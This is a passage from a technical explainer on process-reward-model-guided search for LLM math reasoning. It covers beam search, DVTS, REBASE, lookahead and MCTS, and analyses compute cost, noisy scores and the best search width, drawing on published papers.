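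This matters most when viable first steps are rare. Suppose only 5% are viable, the budget is 64, and $M = 4$. About three of the 16 subtrees will contain a viable first step, and the other 13 can succeed only if the policy model later corrects a bad one. Beam search would also start with about three viable candidates, but with accurate scores it could soon use the whole budget to extend them.

Hugging Face found that beam search did better at small budgets and DVTS at large ones, where DVTS helped mainly on easy and medium problems. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, with policy models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, DVTS did well on easy and medium problems and beam search was better on hard ones. They called a problem easy if the policy model solved it in at least half of its attempts, and hard if it solved it in less than a tenth. Independent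 sampling was best for easy problems with smaller models and for all problems with a 72-billion-parameter model.

*ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also confirmed the collapse, reporting that standard beam search ends up with few distinct paths even when the beam is wide, and that this lowers its accuracy.

### Sharing out the next steps

REBASE (short for reward balanced search) gives high-scoring candidates more next steps without reducing all the others to zero. Its procedure is:

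1. Write $N$ first steps and score them.
2. Set aside any completed solutions and reduce the budget by their number.
3. Divide the remaining budget $N'$ among the unfinished candidates according to their scores.
4. Write that many next steps for each, score them, and repeat from 2 until there are $N$ solutions or the search reaches its depth limit.

Candidate $j$, with score $R_j$, receives

$$W_j = \mathrm{round}\left(N' \, \frac{e^{R_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}}\right)$$

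next steps. The parameter $\tau$ sets how evenly the search divides the budget. A low value approaches greedy search and a high value treats all candidates alike.

With $\tau = 0.2$, as in Hooper and colleagues' experiments, A would get 3 continuations, B would get 2, and C, E and F would get 1 each. The other three of the eight first steps in the example, D, G and H, would get none. So E is kept, as it is in DVTS, but gets a smaller share of the budget than it does there.

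Rounding affects how many next steps the search writes. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, round to the nearest whole number, as above. Hooper and colleagues' formula always rounds up, which in this example would keep all eight candidates and write 12 next steps instead of 8. An implementation that rounds up needs a cap, or it will exceed its budget.

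### Looking ahead before choosing

*Lookahead search* is beam search with a different way of scoring. Before judging a candidate, it lets the policy model continue for a few steps:

1. Write the $N$ candidates as in beam search.
2. From each one, write up to $k$ further steps, stopping early if the solution ends.
3. Score the end of this continuation with the PRM and give that score to the candidate.
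4. Keep the $B$ best candidates, write $M$ next steps for each, and repeat from 2.

Snell and colleagues always take the policy model's most likely continuation at point 2, so that random sampling doesn't add noise to the score. The PRM still scores each candidate once per round, but the policy model writes up to $k + 1$ steps for every candidate instead of one. They therefore count the compute as $N \times (k+1)$ solutions. A budget of 256 with $k = 3$ allows only 64 candidates per round. As in beam search, the search can't return to a path it has dropped.

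Looking ahead makes sense if the score estimates the chance of eventual success, because success is easier to predict when more of the solution is written. If the PRM scores correctness instead, looking ahead can hide a mistake. In the flamingo solution, a lookahead of one step would raise the score that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gives the faulty step from 0.19 to 0.98. Taking the minimum score over the step and its continuation would avoid this.

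Snell and colleagues used a value-type PRM, and lookahead still generally did worse than their other methods with the same compute. They suspect that the extra text generated for lookahead didn't help enough to justify the compute it used.

### Searches that can go back

*Greedy best-first search* deletes nothing. It keeps a list, called the frontier, of all the partial solutions that it has not yet extended:

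1. Put the problem on the frontier.
2. Take the partial solution with the highest score from anywhere on the frontier.
3. Write $M$ next steps for it, score them and add them to the frontier.
4. Repeat from 2 until the search reaches a complete solution or uses up its budget.

The search chooses which path to extend by score alone, and the PRM scores $M$ new candidates for every extension. The search can return to a neglected path whenever that path has the highest remaining score. The drawback is that the amount of computation no longer depends on the length of the solution, because the search may extend one early step after another without completing any path.

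In the example, after extending A and then A1, the search has complete solutions that score at most 0.72. B (0.85) and A2 (0.84) are still on the frontier, so a search that stops only when a complete solution has the top score goes back to extend them first. If scores tend to fall as solutions get longer, early steps will usually score highest.

Something similar probably happened in Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, where greedy best-first search reached an answer only 52.7% of the time. They also tried a version intended to favour longer partial solutions, which did so 57.1% of the time. Its published formula multiplies the score by $D - d$, where $D$ is the maximum depth and $d$ the current depth. That factor shrinks as the solution grows, so anyone reusing the formula should check that it favours longer solutions as intended.

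*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) also keeps its old paths, but it records how often it has tried each one. Every iteration has four phases:

1. **Selection.** Start at the problem and move down the existing tree, choosing one child at each level, until reaching a partial solution that has no children.
2. **Expansion.** Write several next steps for it and add them to the tree.
3. **Rollout.** Continue from a new step to a complete solution.
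4. **Backing up.** Score the result and use it to update the value and visit count of every partial solution on the path back to the problem.

Selection balances a high value against a lack of attention. In Huang and colleagues' version, the search moves from $s$ to the child $s'$ with the highest

$$V(s') + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{1 + n(s')}}$$

where $V$ is the current value, $n$ the number of visits and $c$ the weight on exploration. Suppose the search has visited the parent ten times. One child has a value of 0.80 after nine visits and the other has 0.50 after one. With $c = 1$, they get 1.28 and 1.57, so the search tries the weaker child again. With $c = 0.2$, they get 0.90 and 0.71, and it stays with the stronger one. As the parent's visits add up, a neglected child's bonus grows, and so even a path with a poor value can come back.

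Two programs can both be called MCTS and use the PRM differently. Cinquin and colleagues let the policy model write the rollout without the PRM's guidance, score only the complete solution, and give each step on the path the average score of the rollouts through it. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores several candidates at every step of the rollout and follows the best, so its rollout is itself a greedy search. It also backs up the maximum score instead of the average. If three rollouts through a step score 0.30, 0.40 and 0.95, the average is 0.55 and the maximum is 0.95. The maximum is right if the 0.95 comes from a correct solution, but a single overrated solution is enough to draw the search back to that step.

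Snell and colleagues argue that MCTS's exploration is mainly useful for learning a value function, and that a search that already has a trained PRM should exploit the PRM instead. They therefore tested lookahead, which they regard as MCTS without the random parts. Their argument is strongest when the PRM is accurate. If the PRM has underrated a good path, the exploration bonus brings the search back to that path.

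### Tokens, time and memory

Cinquin and colleagues counted the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that each search generated across their 23 problem sets. Independent solutions averaged about ten steps.

| Search | Next steps per extension | Tokens generated | Reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | none | 82 million | 98.2% |
| Greedy, beam width 1 | 6 | 56 million | 97.9% |
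| Greedy, beam width 1 | 20 | 187 million | 98.2% |
| Beam search, beam width 4 | 6 | 202 million | 98.7% |
| Greedy best-first search | 8 | 652 million | 52.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 8 | 894 million | 97.8% |

Beam search with a pool of 24 candidates took about two and a half times as much compute as eight independent solutions, close to the threefold difference in pool size. MCTS took almost 11 times as much because it generates many rollouts. The gap between beam search and MCTS depends on the settings. Using Llama 3.1 8B and a PRM on MATH-500, Huang and colleagues measured 8,100 tokens and 151 seconds per problem for beam search with 16 candidates, and 17,600 tokens and 256 seconds for MCTS with 100 iterations.

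Running time depends on more than the number of tokens generated. In beam search, the PRM can't compare the candidates until the policy model has finished the longest one, and *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) measures the resulting delay. Running time also depends on memory use. A language model stores intermediate results, known as the *KV cache*, for the text it has already processed, and partial solutions that begin with the same steps can share them. The candidates in a collapsed beam share almost all of their cache, so the search runs fast. In Hooper and colleagues' measurements with a 34-billion-parameter policy model and 256 candidates, REBASE needed about as many operations as beam search but took considerably longer, because its more varied paths needed more memory.

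Running the PRM also takes computation. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimate that scoring takes well under 1% as much computation as generation, because their search scores text only at the end of long blocks. That estimate looks too low. A scoring model has to process all the text in a block before it can score the end, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs about as many operations to read a token as a policy model of the same size needs to write one. Reading is much faster because the model can process many tokens at once, but this doesn't reduce the number of operations. With a 7-billion-parameter PRM and a 1-billion-parameter policy model, the PRM could easily account for most of the computation.

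### Settings that affect the result

The usual way to split a solution into steps is at blank lines, as Cinquin and colleagues do. This method depends on how the policy model lays out its solutions, so the prompt matters. Hugging Face used a prompt from Meta, Llama's developer, that asks for numbered steps with headings on harder problems. A limit on step length is also useful in case the model never leaves a blank line. Liu and colleagues allow 2,048 tokens per step and 8,192 per solution. Steps are hard to define for models that reason at great length, so Wang and colleagues score blocks of 4,096 tokens instead.

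Extending a solution in pieces can also corrupt it. Hugging Face lost several days to two faults in how its software formatted text for Llama 3. The default template removed line breaks from the end of each piece, so the input no longer marked where the last step had ended, and the model wrote strange continuations. The software also inserted a second start-of-text marker, which badly reduced accuracy even though the solutions still looked mostly coherent. Comparing the exact input for a resumed solution with the input for the same solution written in one go can reveal such faults.

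*Temperature* controls how randomly the policy model picks tokens. At 0 it always picks the most likely one, so all $M$ next steps would be the same, leaving nothing to search over. Too high a temperature makes the steps worse. Hugging Face settled on 0.8 after its model began to insert Chinese characters at 1.0, while Hooper and colleagues used 1.0 with other models. Liu and colleagues used 0.7, as did Cinquin and colleagues.

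Even at these temperatures, many candidates are near-duplicates. Huang and colleagues ran beam search on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 20 partial solutions and generating 20 next steps for each. They used a separate model to convert the continuations into vectors representing their meaning. Most pairs from the same parent had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The more similar the continuations were, the fewer different answers they led to, with an average correlation of about −0.5. They found the same redundancy with MCTS, with the larger Qwen3-32B, and on questions outside mathematics.

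Exact duplicates are easy to remove before scoring. For rewordings, Hooper and colleagues group candidates by the meaning of their latest step. "The average speed is the total distance divided by the total time" would share a group with a sentence that tells the reader to divide the distance by the time. Their method, ETS, then chooses the set $S$ of candidates that maximises

$$w(S) - \lambda_b\, v(S) + \lambda_d\, c(S)$$

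Here $w(S)$ is the set's share of all the candidates' REBASE weights, which favours high scores. The penalty $v(S)$ is the share of the tree's nodes that the search must hold in memory to keep the set, and $c(S)$ is the share of the groups that the set covers. The two $\lambda$s set how much $v(S)$ and $c(S)$ count relative to $w(S)$. On MATH-500 with 256 candidates, choosing sets this way cut the KV cache by a factor of 1.8 and raised throughput by a factor of 1.4 compared with REBASE. Accuracy was 52.8%, against 52.0% for REBASE.

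Huang and colleagues save computation when the candidates from one parent are very similar. Their search then keeps only the two with the highest scores and generates fewer next steps for each. Applied to DVTS on MATH-500, this cut the tokens per problem from 12,100 to 4,900, while accuracy fell from 60.7% to 59.0%, which is within the variation between runs. They warn that steps that differ by only one digit or sign can lead to different answers. "12 are pink" and "18 are pink" are nearly the same sentence, so in mathematics it is safer to compare the numbers and formulas before treating two steps as duplicates.

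A search also needs a limit on depth. Snell and colleagues stop after 40 rounds, which is plenty for solutions of about ten steps. *Guided by Gut* (2025) also stops when the text gets too long or very repetitive. As the search nears the limit, it prompts the model for a final answer so that a long solution still produces a usable one.

Some solutions finish before others. If finished solutions stay in the pool, they are ranked against partial ones. This comparison can be unfair because several PRMs tend to give the final step the lowest score. REBASE avoids this by setting finished solutions aside, and beam search can do the same.

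The last choice is how to get one answer from the completed solutions. Suppose two solutions answer 30, with scores of 0.95 and 0.65, and three answer 24, with 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Taking the highest score gives 30. A majority vote, which *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) includes as a variant of beam search, gives 24. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and also gives 24, by 1.65 to 1.60. Snell and colleagues use the weighted vote, and Wang and colleagues found it much better than taking the highest score at the end of a search. In any vote, equal answers written in different forms, such as $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$, have to be counted together. Hugging Face converts each answer to a standard form first, because comparing them in pairs was sometimes slower than generating the solutions.

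After a beam search, a vote among the solutions carries less information than their number suggests. If the beam has collapsed, the solutions may differ only in their last few steps, and sixteen votes for an answer of 30 may all come from the same mistake in step 2. DVTS generates the steps in each subtree separately, so agreement between subtrees is stronger evidence. Recording how many different first steps survive to the end takes almost no extra compute and shows whether the solutions share a beginning or developed separately.

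## How wide to search when the scores are noisy

A larger candidate pool is more likely to contain at least one viable candidate, but it is also more likely to contain a wrong one that scores high by chance. Which effect is larger depends on how well the PRM separates good candidates from bad ones and on the kinds of errors it makes.

### Lucky scores among many candidates

Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error:

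$$R_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The errors in the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. One of the $n$ candidates is right, with quality $\mu_c$, and the other $n-1$ are wrong, each with quality $\mu_w$. The gap $\Delta = \mu_c - \mu_w$ is positive, so on average the right candidate outscores any particular wrong one.

But the search takes the highest score in the pool, and one of many wrong candidates will probably have a large positive error. The chance that a normal error exceeds $z\sigma$ is roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$, so about $(n-1)e^{-z^2/2}$ of the wrong candidates exceed it. That number is 1 when $z = \sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, with the natural logarithm. The best wrong candidate therefore scores about

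$$\mu_w + \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

The right candidate gets no such bonus, because it has only one draw. The bonus is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ for large pools, but this approximation is somewhat too high at the pool sizes that searches use. The exact average is 0.85σ for three wrong candidates, 1.74σ for 15 and 2.34σ for 63. The bonus grows slowly, so going from 16 candidates to 64 adds only 0.6σ.

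In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule for how wide to search. They consider a pool useful as long as the bonus is smaller than the quality gap. Solving $\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ for $n$ gives the largest useful pool:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For $\Delta/\sigma$ = 1, 2 and 3, this limit is about 2.6, 8.4 and 91 candidates. Dalal and colleagues keep $k$ paths and generate $k$ next steps from each, which gives a pool of $k^2$ candidates, so the three limits correspond to beam widths of 1, 2 and 9. Because the ratio is squared in the exponent, they recommend improving the scorer before widening the beam.

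### The test on MR-BEN

Dalal and colleagues tested the rule on MR-BEN, a benchmark of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They ran beam search with widths of 1 to 4 and compared two scorers, a Math-Shepherd PRM and perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the policy model, so the search kept the paths to which the model gave the highest probability. At width 1, the model writes one solution, with no selection.

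| Policy model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Perplexity gave no meaningful gain at any width, while the PRM added 3.4 to 8.9 points. Most of that gain came from widening the pool from 1 to 4, which added 2.1 to 8.5 points. Widening it from 4 to 16 added only 0.4 to 2.0 more.

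The experiment shows clearly that the scorer matters. It is a weak test of the formula, because Dalal and colleagues never measured $\Delta$ or $\sigma$. They inferred a useful width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM from the same accuracy figures that the formula should have predicted. Any result could be matched to some value of $\Delta/\sigma$ in this way. The PRM results were also best at the widest beam tested, so the experiment didn't find the point at which widening starts to hurt. (Each combination of subject and random seed at width 4 took about a week on one GPU.)

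### What noise alone can do

The argument also has a gap, because a single sample is usually wrong. When a pool exceeds $\hat n$, the best wrong candidate outscores the right one on average, and Dalal and colleagues conclude that the search should then do worse than a single sample. But if one candidate in 16 is right, a random pick finds it 6% of the time, so the search only has to succeed more often than that to do better. The table gives the exact chance that the right candidate has the highest score, under the same assumptions.

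| Pool | Random pick | Δ/σ = 1 | Δ/σ = 2 | Δ/σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 82% | 96% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 59% | 87% |
| 64 | 2% | 11% | 38% | 73% |

With $\Delta/\sigma = 1$, a pool of 64 is about 25 times the supposed limit. The search picks a wrong candidate 89% of the time, yet it finds the right one seven times as often as a random pick would. Search beats a random pick for any positive gap, because a candidate whose scores run higher than the others' is more likely than any of them to get the top score.

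Holding the number of right candidates at one is also unrealistic, because a policy model that writes more candidates usually writes more right ones. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the exact accuracy of taking the top-scored of $N$ independent candidates when a fixed share $p$ of them is right:

$$P_N = N\,p\;\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G_c}\big[H(Y)^{N-1}\big]$$

Here $G_c$ is the distribution of correct candidates' scores, and $H(Y)$ is the probability that a random candidate scores below $Y$. Each of the $N$ candidates is correct with probability $p$ and wins only if the other $N-1$ all score lower. As $N$ grows, $P_N$ approaches the fraction of the very highest-scoring candidates that are correct.

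When right and wrong candidates have normal noise with the same variance, that share is 100%. At a score of $y$, the ratio of right to wrong candidates is proportional to $e^{\Delta y/\sigma^2}$, so a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be right. A larger pool raises the top score, and so raises accuracy. Independent noise therefore explains why a search often picks wrong steps, but not why it would do worse than picking at random, or get worse as it widens.

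The drops for Llama and Mistral under perplexity scoring need another explanation. Chance may be part of it, since Llama's 5.4-point drop came with standard errors of 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4. Bias may also contribute, because perplexity scoring favors conventional wording, and a common mistake can be more predictable than a correct but unusual step.

Dalal and colleagues support their account with 25 questions on which a single sample was right and the search with width 4 was wrong. The wrong path consistently scored higher than the right one. But a search that maximises a score will nearly always end with a higher score than a single sample, even when its answer is right. Telling noise from bias would require comparing the average scores of right and wrong candidates within the same pools.

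### Errors that make selection worse than chance

The simplest such error is a bias that makes wrong candidates score higher on average than right ones. But selection can also fall below chance even when right candidates score higher on average. In the next table, 20% of candidates are right and $\Delta$ equals the standard deviation of the right candidates' errors. In the last column, the errors of wrong candidates are 50% larger.

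| Candidates | Accuracy, equal noise | Accuracy, wrong candidates noisier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 38% | 31% |
| 16 | 56% | 29% |
| 64 | 70% | 20% |
| 256 | 80% | 12% |

When wrong candidates have noisier scores than correct ones, widening the search helps only up to a certain pool size. A moderately high score is still a good sign, so picking the top scorer from a small pool helps. In a larger pool, the top score can be so extreme that it probably belongs to a wrong candidate. PRMs could plausibly behave like this, because there are more ways for a step to be wrong than right, and the training data covers only some of the possible errors.

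Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, cause a milder failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how average quality changes as the score threshold for accepting candidates rises. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently light tails, average quality keeps rising, without bound if quality is unbounded. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, extreme scores reflect large errors rather than high quality, so average quality returns to that of an unselected candidate but doesn't fall below it.

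A fall below it requires errors that depend on quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normal errors weaken the link between score and quality only very slowly, that power-law errors can turn the correlation negative, and that the worst case is when the tail of the error varies with true quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when quality and error both have light tails. That can't hold for every form of dependence, since both kinds of error in the table are normal and accuracy still falls to 12%.

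Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models for chat responses and found them consistent with light tails, but they caution that real errors are probably not independent of quality. Also, many PRMs output probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so their scores have no long tail. With such a PRM, the accuracy of a wide search depends on which candidates score near the top of the scale. Iyengar analyzes this case by sorting scores into bins. As the pool grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct candidates in the highest occupied bin. If 40% of the candidates with scores above 0.99 are wrong, widening the search won't raise its accuracy above 60%. The wrong last step of the flamingo solution, which scored 1.00, would be in that bin.

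Correlated errors can also make selection worse than picking at random. Suppose $\Delta = \sigma/2$ and three of four candidates are right but are rewordings of one another, so they share a single error. The wrong candidate then wins 36% of the time, because the three right candidates have only one chance of a good score between them. A random pick would be wrong only 25% of the time. This is a concern for step-level search, where most continuations of the same path are near-duplicates.

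Averaging scores from several models does not necessarily remove errors that the models share. Averaging four scores with independent errors would double $\Delta/\sigma$, raising the formula's limit from 2.6 candidates to 8.4 if the ratio started at 1. But a PRM normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the extra scores have to come from other models, which often make the same mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems in Iyengar's data, a third were judged correct by at least six of eight language models.

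### How the risk builds up over a search

A search makes many selections, and it can lose the last viable path at any of them. Joo and Klabjan prove a lower limit on how often this happens to a greedy search. They assume each score is the true value plus a bias plus noise. The bias can differ between candidates but has an upper limit. The noise is normal and independent across candidates, with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at step $t$. Neither the limit on the bias nor $\sigma_t$ increases with depth, since the outcome becomes clearer as the solution nears its end.

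Let the pool contain $N^\star$ viable and $N^-$ non-viable candidates, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise. For any number $\lambda$,

$$\Pr(\text{greedy picks a non-viable candidate}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N^\star}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N^-}\right]$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate has an error above $\lambda$. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate has an error above $\Gamma + \lambda$, which is enough to beat them all. The choice of $\lambda$ that makes the product largest gives the strongest result.

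With one viable candidate, 15 non-viable ones and $\Gamma = 2\sigma$, the theorem gives a lower bound of 20% on the failure rate. The true rate is 41% if all candidates of each kind have the same quality. With four viable candidates among the 16, the bound falls to 2% and the true rate to 6%. The PRM is equally noisy in both cases, so a stronger policy model, which proposes more viable candidates, can help the search as much as a better PRM.

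A wider beam helps because the search loses every viable path only if the beam fills with non-viable candidates that outscore all the viable ones. For a beam of width $B$, the theorem therefore uses the chance of at least $B$ lucky non-viable candidates instead of at least one. In the example with one viable candidate, keeping four of the 16 candidates instead of one cuts the true failure rate from 41% to 11%. The argument about lucky scores counts only against enlarging the pool, not against widening the beam.

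The chances of survival multiply across selections. A search that keeps a viable path with probability 0.97 at each of 20 selections has one at the end only 54% of the time. To reach 90%, it needs about 0.995 per selection. Joo and Klabjan show more generally that the probability of survival is at most the expected product of $1 - \delta_t$ over all steps, where $\delta_t$ is a lower bound on the failure rate at step $t$. Long solutions are riskier in this analysis because they involve more selections. Its assumptions don't make any single late selection riskier, although the paper's abstract describes bad candidates as more likely to get spuriously high scores at greater depth.

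The figure of 54% is too pessimistic if the risk varies between problems. If the search always keeps a viable path on half the problems and keeps one with probability 0.94 per selection on the other half, the average per selection is still 0.97, but about 65% of searches end with a viable path. A policy model that corrects its mistakes also does better than the product implies, because the theorem assumes that a search can't recover once it has lost every viable path.

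Joo and Klabjan also warn that enlarging the pool may not help. Under their noise assumption alone, a larger pool does help if the share of viable candidates stays fixed, for the reason Iyengar's formula shows. The warning applies when the bias favours non-viable candidates strongly enough to cancel their lower value, because each extra candidate is then another chance to pick one the PRM overrates.

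One of the paper's experiments isolates independent noise by adding normally distributed errors to the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM that guided Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100 MATH-500 problems. Ordinary beam search solved 71 problems without added noise, 73 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 62 with 1.0 and 59 with 3.0. (The paper also gives 76 as the figure without added noise, but its percentage changes fit 71.) Tripling the standard deviation from 1.0 to 3.0 reduced the number solved by only three, as one would expect if independent noise makes selection more random but no worse than random. The paper's maximin method, which accounts for scoring errors when choosing candidates, lost less accuracy.

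### When a larger budget provably helps

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the risk of losing the right path in a beam search can shrink as the budget grows. Its search works token by token and doesn't use a PRM. It samples $N$ next tokens for each path, estimates each token's probability from how often it appears, and keeps the paths with the highest estimated probability. A reward model scores only the completed solutions.

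The proof depends on three conditions:

1. The policy model must write each token of the right solution often enough. If the least likely of these tokens has a probability of 2%, the *coverage coefficient* $C$ is $1/0.02 = 50$.
2. The search must discard rarely sampled tokens before ranking the paths. Without this filter, He and colleagues construct a case in which the search loses the right solution at least half the time unless $N$ exceeds $C^2/16$. With it, the required $N$ grows only about in proportion to $C$.
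3. At every length, the right path must be more probable than every other path of the same length. The average lead per token in log-probability must be at least some $\kappa > 0$.

For a solution of $L$ tokens and a beam width of $b$, the probability of losing the right path is then at most

$$L\exp\!\left(-\frac{N}{2CL^2}\right) + \frac{2C}{b}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\kappa^2 N}{48C}\right)$$

The first term covers the filter removing a correct token, and the second covers the correct path dropping out of the beam. Both shrink exponentially as $N$ grows. The advantage over independent sampling is in $C$, because the search has to get only one token right at a time, while sampling complete solutions until one has every token right can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with $L$.

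The third condition is very demanding. It also applies to paths that differ from the right one only in their last token, so the right token must always be the most likely next one. A policy model that always wrote its most likely token would then produce the right solution without any search. Search is needed only because He and colleagues assume that it has no access to the exact probabilities and must estimate them from samples. They also show that without this condition, a beam of width 1 will in some cases discard the right path at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

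The sample budgets are also impractical. For a solution of only 20 tokens with $C = 50$ and $\kappa = 1$, bringing the bound down to 5% takes about 240,000 samples per path at every token. A variant that chooses the final answer by probability alone needs about 15,000 with a beam width of 4. These figures come from worst-case guarantees, but the method used far fewer samples in simulations.

Even an unlimited search budget does not remove the error of the final reward model. This error can add up to $2\sqrt{\bar C \epsilon^2}$ to the expected loss of reward, where $1/\bar C$ is the probability of writing the whole correct solution in one attempt and $\epsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error. With $\bar C = 100$ and $\epsilon^2 = 0.01$, the term is 2, which exceeds the worst possible loss of 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

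No part of this proof transfers directly to PRM scores. A comparable guarantee would require the PRM to rank a viable path near the top of the pool at every selection, which high average step accuracy doesn't ensure.

### Setting the width in practice

Some labeled partial solutions are enough to estimate $\Delta/\sigma$. If the errors are normal, with the same spread for right and wrong candidates, a random right candidate outscores a random wrong one with probability $\Phi(\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt2))$, so a probability of 75% means $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.95. The candidates compared should be for the same problem, because PRMs tend to give higher scores on easy problems, and mixing problems makes a PRM look better at telling right from wrong than it is. For a verifier of software fixes, Iyengar measured 79% when comparing candidates across problems and 75% within the same problem.

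Data from Cinquin and colleagues allow a rough estimate for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Its scores have a correlation with correctness of 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. If half the solutions are right, these correspond to ratios of about 1.2 and 0.8, and the formula would allow pools of only two or three candidates. Actual searches use far larger pools. The formula is too strict, so a low ratio is better read as a sign that extra candidates will add little.

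That matches what happened when Cinquin and colleagues enlarged the pool of their greedy search from 6 candidates to 20. Accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%, while token use more than tripled. They also tried an adaptive pool size, sampling for as long as the expected improvement in the top score exceeded a penalty for each additional sample. This rule makes sense if a higher score means a better step. It reached 70.5% with a constant penalty and 71.4% with one that changed during the search.

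Other PRMs respond differently to a larger pool. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept the beam width at 4 and generated 4, 8 or 12 continuations per path, with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy model. With a 4-billion-parameter scorer, the paper's method had its clearest advantage at 12 continuations, where it beat an outcome-supervised value model by 4.9 points on both sets of problems. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations. A pool size tuned for one PRM therefore needs retesting with another.

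Without step labels, one can check the margin between the two best scores at each selection. In Dalal and colleagues' perplexity runs on biology questions, this margin was below 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. In one such selection, the path to the right answer lost to a wrong one by 0.009. A small margin can also mean that the top two candidates are equally good or are the same step in different words, so it is a warning only when they lead to different answers.

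Dalal and colleagues also suggest a pilot run that compares beam widths of 1 and 2 on problems with known answers. This is the most direct test because it measures accuracy and needs no assumptions about the errors. In their setup, though, going from a width of 1 to 2 also increases the pool from one candidate to four. Adding a run with a width of 1 and four continuations would show whether a gain comes from the larger pool or from keeping a second path.

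## Comparing step-guided search with independent sampling

The simplest alternative to step-guided search is independent sampling, followed by a majority vote or best-of-N selection. Some published comparisons favour search and others favour independent sampling. Differences in the models and problems explain some of the disagreement, but much of it comes from how researchers defined the budget and success.

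### What a fair comparison holds equal

The two methods should cost the same, and the number of candidates is a poor measure of cost. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, split the total into generation and evaluation:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{eval}}$$

Evaluation includes scoring, decisions during the search and the final choice of an answer. To measure generation and evaluation in the same unit, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* uses the common estimate that a model with $P$ parameters needs about $2PT$ operations to process $T$ tokens. For example, when it pairs a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy model with a 7-billion-parameter PRM, each token takes about 6 billion operations to generate and 14 billion to score.

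Beam search can use more compute than best-of-N even when both generate the same amount of text. If the software resends the whole partial solution after each step, the PRM processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps for a ten-step solution. Keeping the PRM's cache between steps lets it process each step only once.

| Method | Writing | Scoring | Total, in billions of operations per token written |
|---|---|---|---|
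| Majority voting | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Best-of-N | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Beam search, PRM keeps its cache | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Beam search, PRM rereads everything | 6 | 77 | 83 |

With the compute that best-of-16 uses, this policy model could generate 53 solutions for a majority vote. Many papers leave out the verifier's compute. Snell and colleagues count it as doubling the total, which is right for a PRM the size of the policy model.

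Coverage must also be measured separately from the accuracy of the chosen answer. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct. The methods can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Suppose each independent solution to a problem has a 20% chance of being correct. A set of 16 then has a 97% chance of including a correct one, and if the PRM picks a correct one in 60% of those cases, accuracy is 58%. Suppose beam search instead returns 16 near-copies of one solution that has a 70% chance of being correct. Its coverage and accuracy are both 70%, so its coverage is 27 points lower than that of independent sampling, but its accuracy is 12 points higher.

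The gap between the two measures is also large in practice. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 solutions to each of 120 competition problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, was 91.7%, but the most common answer was right on only 78.3% of problems, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt. Coverage is the right measure when a program can check every solution, as in formal proof, but otherwise it is only an upper limit on the accuracy of selecting one of the sampled solutions.

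Both methods should use the same rule for choosing the final answer. When Liu and colleagues used Skywork-PRM-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 83.0% to 87.0% when only that rule changed.

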